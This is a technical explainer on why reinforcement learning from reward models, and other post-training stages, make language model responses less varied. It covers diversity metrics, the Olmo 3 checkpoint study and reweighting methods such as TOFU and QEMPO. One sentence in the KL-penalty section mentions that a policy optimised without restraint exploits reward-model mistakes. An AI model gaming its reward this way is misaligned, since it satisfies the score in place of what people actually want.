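# Why reinforcement learning from reward models makes responses alike, and reweighting methods meant to keep them varied

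## Reinforcement learning from a reward model, and how variety is measured

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different response each time. Most models in public use have also gone through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well. This improves the responses by most measures of quality but also tends to make them more alike. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) describes a typical case in which a current model, asked repeatedly for a story with a particular title, produces stories with much the same characters, events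 and style.

Homogenisation is a loss of variety among a model's responses, mainly among multiple responses to the same prompt. Papers also call it mode collapse or diversity collapse.

### From pretrained model to reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses to example prompts.

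In the next stage, preference training, people or other AI models pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that was preferred. One method is to fit a reward model to these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Many recipes now add a round of reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which is based on an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes a test.

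The amount of data used at each training stage has changed considerably. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Any of these stages could have made a finished model's responses less varied.

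### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer. The difficulty is that judges supply choices and no numbers, and the standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another:

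P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the judged pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

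The finished reward model scores each response separately, so a tenth version of the same advice gets the same score as the first. That single score also has to represent all the judges, even when they disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to open-ended prompts, with 25 people rating each item. They found that reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that were similar in overall quality but that annotators disagreed about.

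### The objective and its penalty

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from the start of this stage serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The usual aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref, and the KL coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Lambert explains that the penalty is used because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized for its scores without restraint ends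 up exploiting its mistakes.

The penalty also discourages the policy from losing variety, but only weakly when β is small. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over only 50 of them has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, and one that always gives the same response has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty for always giving the same response lowers the reward by 0.46. With β at 0.001, the setting that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it lowers the reward by only 0.0046, which is negligible if a correct answer earns 1. Some developers leave the penalty out.

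### The GRPO advantage, worked through

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the algorithm behind most of the cases that matter for homogenisation here. For each prompt the policy writes several responses, called a group, and GRPO judges each one against the others. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

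Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

In an invented example, four responses to the prompt "My friend lost her job today. What can I do for her tonight?" have scores with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
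|---|---|---|---|
| Cook her dinner. | 0.76 | +0.06 | +1.00 |
| Make an evening meal for your friend. | 0.72 | +0.02 | +0.33 |
| Prepare supper so she can eat. | 0.72 | +0.02 | +0.33 |
| Help her work out what severance pay she is owed. | 0.60 | −0.10 | −1.67 |

Dividing by the standard deviation turns a modest gap in reward into a large adjustment. Here the fourth response scores a tenth of a point below the mean and receives the largest adjustment in the group. It is also the only response with a different idea, but the formula doesn't account for that.

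Implementations differ in the details of this calculation. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on loss functions for this kind of training, adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores are nearly equal, and notes that the choice of standard deviation formula affects the estimate. The table divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do for a sample, would give +0.87, +0.29, +0.29 and −1.44. The variant Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it uses the third column unchanged. According to Lambert, the reason is that this division gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly differ.

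### What counts as variety

Papers use the word "diversity" for at least three different quantities. One is token entropy, which measures the policy's uncertainty at a single position. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Engineers like it because it takes almost no extra computation during training. But entropy can be high at a position where the options differ only in wording, such as "dinner", "supper" and "a meal", and the advice is the same whichever is chosen. A policy can also have low entropy at nearly every position and still produce two quite different answers, depending on one early token.

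Work on homogenisation is chiefly concerned with variety among answers to one prompt, which a user sees when pressing "regenerate". Variety across prompts is how much responses to different questions differ from each other, for instance in opening, tone or layout. A model can have plenty of one kind and little of the other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both.

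### The measures

Self-BLEU measures how much wording a set of responses shares. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is calculated by scoring each response with the others as references, then averaging the results, so a high value means much repeated phrasing and little variety. Karouzos and colleagues use a different measure of wording, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which counts the distinct word sequences in a set of responses and corrects for length. A high EAD means the responses are varied.

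Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A trained sentence encoder turns each response into a vector, and the embedding similarity of two responses is the cosine between their vectors. The mean distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, so it is zero when the encoder gives all the responses vectors that point in the same direction.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. To compute it, one puts the cosines for K responses into a K-by-K table, divides by K, finds the eigenvalues λ of the result and takes exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score is 1 if all the responses are identical and K if they have nothing in common. Karouzos and colleagues point out that mean embedding distance is computed from the same similarities, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

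Another measure, NLI diversity, is based on the logical relations between responses. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An NLI classifier compares each pair of responses in both directions, and the pair's similarity is the probability of "follows" minus the probability of "contradicts". NLI diversity is one minus the average similarity. A value near 0 means the responses imply each other, near 1 means they are unrelated, and above 1 means they contradict each other more than they imply each other.

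In the example about the friend, suppose that training has removed the reply about severance pay and the policy now writes "Get some hot food on the table tonight" instead. Suppose also that an encoder gives any two dinner replies a similarity of 0.8, and gives a dinner reply and the severance reply a similarity of 0.3.

| Measure | Three dinner replies and one on severance pay | Four dinner replies |
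|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 24 of 26 | 24 of 24 |
| Word pairs shared between replies | none | none |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The wording of the second set is, if anything, more varied, since no word occurs twice. Self-BLEU in its usual form would be zero for both sets. The measures based on meaning fall, and NLI diversity should fall too, since the four dinner replies come close to implying one another. The same thing happens in real models. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open model family, with its fully trained reasoning version on a set of story prompts. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, so a study that counted only words would have reported a large gain in variety.

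Pass@k belongs with these measures, although it measures success. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Two models can each get half their answers right on the first try but differ in pass@4. If one has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@4 is 94%. If the other always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest, its pass@4 is 50%. The difference between pass@1 and pass@k therefore gives some indication of useful variety, but a high pass@k alone does not. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a model can score well on pass@k and similar metrics while giving the same good response every time.

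### How similar is too similar?

The Vendi score can overstate variety. In the table, four replies that share the same idea scored 1.8 because the encoder picked up small differences that no reader would care about. Encoders also miss differences that readers would care about, and this has led to a dispute over the best-known evidence for homogenisation.

Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per prompt from each. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Random pairs from the whole pool of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

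Those random pairs mostly answer different questions, so they are expected to differ. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired responses that express different ideas but answer the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from two texts answering the same question. That doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Jiang and colleagues describe their random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

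Schaeffer and colleagues also measured variety without embeddings, by having a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of ideas (the exponential of the entropy of their shares, the same arithmetic as the Vendi score) was 6.2 over all the responses and 1.9 among the 617 that settled on one metaphor. The responses were heavily concentrated on a few ideas, with a long tail of rarer ones. Changing the prompt alone raised measured diversity.

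Neither paper has a matched set of human answers, so it is still unknown how far models fall short of people on these prompts. Similarities among finished models also don't show which part of training caused them. Comparing a model before and after training gives much better evidence of the cause. If the prompts, encoder and sampling settings stay fixed and only the training differs, the earlier model is the baseline, and any similarity that comes from answering the same question appears in both models.

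### Why the loss matters

Reduced variety does its most measurable harm to repeated sampling. A common way to improve answers to mathematics problems is to ask many times and take the majority vote, which only helps if the attempts differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems at the first attempt. The one whose correct responses were twice as varied gained 15 points from a vote over 16 samples, while the other gained 7. The second model had its usual written reasoning switched off, which makes the comparison somewhat less clear. On questions built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse, since the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

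Creative work becomes formulaic when a model's responses are too alike. When Lanchantin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, invent a random person 10,000 times, more than a tenth of the people were called Astrid. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, did not help because quality fell sharply. Developers also train later models on such output, so the narrow range of invented people or stories can carry over to those models.

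Variety is hardest to measure on contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues warn that narrow training data may leave a model with one perspective on questions where people reasonably disagree. They add that their metrics measure how much responses differ, not which views are missing. A model could phrase and argue its answers in many ways and still omit every minority opinion.

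## Where variety is lost in training: the Olmo 3 checkpoints

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early before-and-after comparison using summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, then trained the fine-tuned model against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, at a KL coefficient of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before reinforcement learning and 16 after. Summaries of the same post were substantially less varied after reinforcement learning. Summaries of different posts were also more alike, but only on some measures. But the model wrote better summaries, even of news articles,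 which its training had not covered.

Later runs on the same task suggest that some of this loss is avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a novelty bonus to the learned reward and got summaries 6% to 18% more varied than those from ordinary PPO, depending on the model.

The 2023 result has two limits. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety on its other task, following instructions. The comparison also began with the fine-tuned model, so it did not measure any variety lost during fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separated the stages and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect token-level variety and the variety of whole responses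 differently. By the time Karouzos and colleagues reviewed the literature, different studies had traced the loss of variety to DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning.

### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

Finding where training reduces variety requires copies of a model saved after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these checkpoints for Olmo 3, and in April 2026 Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them: the 7-billion-parameter base model and 12 models trained from it.

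Three of the 12 checkpoints are successive stages of Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They follow SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another three checkpoints are the same stages of Instruct, which answers directly. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning traces and came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The other six, called RL-Zero, had no SFT or DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

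Each checkpoint generated 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks range from summaries, code and mathematics to stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and measured the diversity of the final answers using EAD, mean embedding distance, the Vendi score and (except on code) NLI diversity. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's mean embedding distance by 11%, so the losses from training are probably slightly larger than the study measured.

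### The losses at each stage

The table shows how much the mean embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with similarly little variety. The base model's mean distance of 0.32 fell to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the effective number of different responses among 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. In both, nearly all of the loss came before reinforcement learning began.

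The averages combine tasks with very different results. Think kept 62% of the base model's variety on geometry problems but only 22% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. On story prompts, Think and Instruct each kept 37%, though a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Why the same recipe narrows at different stages

If two similar teachers wrote all the SFT examples, the model learns their narrow range of responses. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO, the next stage, then changes little, because the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what the narrowed model would write anyway. DPO can remove more variety from a model that has more left.

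The results for individual tasks in the Instruct line fit this account well. On HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems), PRISM and WildBench (real users' requests), SFT removed between 61% and 73% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed only another 2 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, algebra, geometry and CRUXEval (a code-reading task), SFT removed only 8% to 10%, and DPO then removed another 42 to 63 points. This is arguably better evidence than the contrast between Think and Instruct, because the model and the training data are the same for every task.

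Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT, so the two lines are not fully separate, and Instruct's loss of 38% is the net result of a 62% fall and a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to the wider range of sources, but they acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own. The two lines also used different preference pairs for DPO. The study therefore shows that the stage of greatest loss varies with the data, but it did not change the data alone to test whether the loss moved.

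The written reasoning could also have reduced variety, since Think reasons before answering and Instruct does not. To test this, the researchers made the Think checkpoints skip their reasoning. On most tasks the answers were about as alike as before, and often less accurate. They conclude that the loss of variety comes from how training changed the model's weights. Summarisation looks like an exception in their data. On Reddit posts, turning the reasoning off doubled the mean embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also cut the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference summary from 38% to 13%, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

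Reinforcement learning had small effects on most tasks. It restored a little variety in Think, mainly in code and summaries, and removed a little in Instruct. The large exception was Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, where this stage reduced variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Mean embedding distance there was 0.105 after SFT, rose to 0.141 after DPO and fell to 0.078 after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 96% to 95%. Karouzos and colleagues' explanation is that the reward for a correct answer concentrated probability on the most common correct method. GSM8K accounts for more than half of Instruct's average loss of 5% in reinforcement learning. Without it, the average would be about 2%.

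### Is the lost variety only lost error?

A base model asked a question may produce a fragment of a web page or a wrong answer. Removing such responses lowers measured variety, but the user loses nothing. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this removal and a change in how models present information together explain most of the apparent loss of variety.

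Lake and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information. On the disputed questions, the chat model's responses shared about twice as many words with one another, but they also averaged 412 words, against 37 for the base model's. A GPT-4 judge rated how fully the chat model's response covered the information in each base response, and how helpful the base response was. The base responses that contained information missing from the chat model's response were mostly unhelpful. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and its answer could change from one attempt to the next. The chat model gave both sides in most of its responses. In the paper's terms, it had lost distributional pluralism (different views across repeated responses) and gained Overton pluralism (a range of reasonable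 views within one response).

The argument works best for questions like these, where one long answer can include everything in five short ones. It doesn't apply to stories, since one story can't contain five others. Even where the argument applies, a judge has to decide which of the missing material was worth having.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the first half of the objection on tasks with checkable answers. They calculated mean embedding distance over all 16 responses and over the correct ones alone. If training had only removed errors, the correct responses would have stayed as varied as before. For Instruct on GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.094 among all responses (from 0.172 to 0.078) and by 0.061 among correct ones (from 0.135 to 0.074). About 65% of the loss therefore came from correct answers becoming more alike.

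The next table sets the shares that they report beside those that follow from their published distances for Instruct.

| Task | Reported share of the loss that is narrowing among correct answers | Share calculated for Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% | 10% |

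The two columns differ greatly only on MBPP. The two shares seem to have been swapped there, so that the reported 38% is the share due to removed errors. A measure of program structure also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. On a scale where 1 means no shared structure, the average difference between two correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

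The HumanEval figure is also weak evidence of how far correct solutions narrowed, because it compares very different sets of problems. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its correct answers cover at most 23 problems, presumably the easiest, while the trained models' correct answers cover nearly all 164.

The objection holds in part, since removing errors explains much of the variety lost in mathematics but little of the loss on IFEval. But the test needs answers that a program can mark right or wrong, and Lake and colleagues made their case on questions without such answers. On PRISM, where Think lost 78% of its variety, part of the fall could come from the model giving both sides more often. Think's NLI diversity on those prompts stayed above 1, so its responses still contradicted one another more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell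 whether that reflects a real range of views or inconsistency.

### What the Olmo results leave open

None of the Olmo checkpoints directly tests the effect of a learned reward. Their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and had no KL penalty. A reward model scores every response on a continuous scale and may prefer one style of correct response to another, while a check on the final answer does neither. The small effects of reinforcement learning in Think and Instruct may therefore not carry over to training with a reward model, where theory gives some reason to expect a larger loss of variety.

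The 93% for RL-Zero also looks less impressive because training barely changed the models' quality, and a model that has barely changed will naturally keep most of its variety. The six RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, about 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On stories, the judge preferred RL-Zero to the base model about half the time, as it would if nothing had changed.

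Reinforcement learning from a base model can greatly reduce the variety of its responses, as RL-Zero's results on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, show. The version trained with general rewards beat the base model in 77% of comparisons but kept only 49% of its variety. The versions trained on code and on instruction following each kept about 55% of the variety. The code version won 55% of its comparisons and the instruction-following version won 33%, so the loss of variety did not always come with better responses.

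Karouzos and colleagues report that response length does not explain their results, but the figures they give average over all the models and compare only tasks. They don't show whether a trained model's responses score as more alike partly because they are longer or shorter than the base model's.

### Does supervised fine-tuning narrow variety or calibrate it?

The Think results make supervised fine-tuning look like the main cause. Two other studies from 2026 examined it on its own and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

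In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned nine models and found that their responses became less varied. They propose that a model fine-tuned on a fairly small dataset learns the common patterns in that dataset but neglects the rare ones, and that it forgets some of the range it acquired in pretraining.

Their remedy, the TOFU loss, has a part for each cause. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example. TOFU multiplies the resulting update by a weight

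g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ · p · (1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p

With γ set to 2, a token that the model already gives a probability of 90% gets a weight of about 0.03, and one at 10% gets about 1.22. Tokens the model already predicts well therefore have much less influence on training. To counter forgetting, TOFU calculates the loss on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so the model can fit the examples while its own probabilities stay less sharp. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that TOFU produces more varied responses than the ordinary loss, at similar quality.

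Skobelev and colleagues asked instead whether a fine-tuned model is as varied as the people whose responses it learns from. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C = Σ p(y)²

They divide the model's collision probability, C, by that of the human responses. A ratio of 1 means the model's responses are as varied as the human ones, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. Suppose four answers to a survey question are equally common among respondents, so C is 0.25. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10% has a C of 0.52. The ratio is 2.1, so the model has about half as many effective choices as the respondents.

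They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on responses to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. They also tested human solutions to programming problems, which they compared by structural similarity. There the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 whether they started above or below it.

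Skobelev and colleagues explain this with a proof that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(human ‖ model), the divergence of the model from the human responses. With a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data it must bring the model's variety close to that of its examples.

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare a model with its state before fine-tuning, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the source of the examples. A closer match to the source means more variety when thousands of people with different opinions answered the questions, but less when two teacher models wrote every example, as they did for Think. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw fine-tuning examples from several models with different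 training, and this advice follows from either study.

### Preference training on models that are already trained

When a finished model gets further preference training, the loss of variety can be quite small. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured four instruction-tuned models before and after a further round of what they call RLHF. In this experiment, that means training on a fixed set of preference pairs, as in DPO, without a separate reward model.

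They compared the result with their own method, QEMPO, which looks for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose expected reward is at least as high as that of ordinary RLHF. In practice QEMPO also trains on preference pairs. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ it minimises

−log σ(c · [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)])

with c set to 0.004. DPO's formula also contains the reference policy, which QEMPO leaves out, so nothing in the loss holds the policy to the responses that the reference policy favoured.

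The table gives their scores for variety of meaning, and for quality on a ten-point scale with GPT-4o as judge.

| Model | Variety: before | After preference training | After QEMPO | Quality: before | After preference training | After QEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 30.2 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.5 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 5.32 | 5.68 | 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 7.78 | 7.90 | 7.92 |
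| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 27.7 | 28.7 | 7.67 | 7.80 | 7.84 |

Ordinary preference training lowered variety of meaning by between 2% and 6% in all four models, while quality rose. Variety of wording went up in two of them. The losses in meaning are much smaller than the 23% drop DPO caused in Instruct, and much closer to the 4% drop in Think. As with Think, the losses were probably small because the models had already gone through their developers' own post-training. The extra round was also only a single pass over the data at a low learning rate. QEMPO raised variety above the starting level in three models and recovered about half of the loss in the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

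Pan and colleagues also tried QEMPO in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. At first entropy grew too much and the reward fell sharply, because the model could satisfy the objective by making its wrong answers more varied. Training became stable once they encouraged entropy only for correct answers. The final model did about as well on the first attempt as a model trained the ordinary way, and better when given many attempts, especially on harder problems.

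An experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) does include a learned reward, but it measures which view a model takes, not how much its responses vary. The researchers trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Every training example preferred the same side. They used SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning against a reward model on Llama-3.1.

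With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side by default, even on topics left out of training, as expected from such one-sided data. They also became worse at arguing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability but left the default largely unchanged. Both effects grew with more training steps and with a weaker KL penalty.

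## Why maximising reward favours a few answers

The Olmo results leave open how much variety a learned reward removes, but the training objective gives part of the answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy that perfect training on the usual objective would produce. With common settings, this policy often puts nearly all its probability on a few answers, in which case better optimisation would make responses more alike.

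### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define another distribution,

G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is zero when π equals G and positive otherwise, so G is the best policy. Z cancels when one compares two answers:

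G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. At a β of 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer about 2.7 times as often as the second. At 0.01 the ratio is about 22,000, and at 0.001, the setting for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it has 44 digits. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, because only the size of the rewards relative to β matters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also make the rewards larger relative to the penalty. In the earlier example the standard deviation was 0.06, so they became about 17 times larger.

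Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that judges prefer y₁ to y₂ are exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). If the reference policy favours neither response, the best policy's odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ are the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. At a β of 1, the policy would choose between the two in the same proportions as the judges, for instance 73% to 27%. At 0.05, the value in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation runs, the same preference would give odds of about 485 million to one, unless the developers had rescaled the scores. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but with a β this small it moves the policy towards near-certainty even where judges have only a mild preference.

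GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula by training a simple policy to choose among 100 possible answers. At a low β, the policy settled on the answer with the highest reward. A high β preserved more of the good answers but also left more probability on the bad ones. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus leads to the same problem, because the best policy is then proportional to exp(r/η), where η is the weight of the bonus.

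*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because G gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy does. These probabilities are indeed above zero, but a user who presses "regenerate" a few times is very unlikely to see an answer that appears once in 22,000 responses.

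### When the rewards are equal

A verifiable reward usually gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. For two correct answers, the exponential term is then 1, and only the reference ratio remains. If the reference policy produces one correct method nine times as often as another, the best policy does too, however strong or weak the penalty set by β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a policy varied only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. But the ratio was already nine to one before training. The result explains why reinforcement learning fails to add variety among correct answers, but not why correct answers would become more alike, as they did for Instruct on GSM8K.

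When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the policy favours. Two answers are equally likely when

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In one simulation, the more familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula makes the two equally likely at a β of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the familiar answer at a β of 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10. A developer could balance two answers by tuning β, but a prompt with many good answers would generally need a different value for each pair.

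### Changing the direction of the KL penalty

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), averages over the policy's responses and mainly penalises those that the target rarely produces. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), averages over the target's responses and penalises the policy for missing any of them. The standard example is fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and several researchers have hoped that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

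The illustration depends on a curve that can't fit the target. When GX-Chen and colleagues used a policy flexible enough to represent both peaks, either direction produced a good fit. Switching the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) also changes the target itself. The best policy becomes

G_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their ratio again stays where the reference policy had it. With unequal rewards, a small β still concentrates the policy on the best answer, though much less sharply. The table applies both formulas to a prompt with only two possible answers, which have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal reference probabilities.

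| β | Ratio with a reverse KL penalty | Ratio with a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 200 |

The direction of the penalty therefore matters more than the paper's emphasis suggests, but changing it doesn't remove the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, training with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL towards any fixed target, so the "mass-covering" label doesn't necessarily apply. Minimising forward KL towards G would mean fine-tuning on samples from G, which developers can't draw directly. Fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring responses approximates this.

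### Is the target at fault, or the training?

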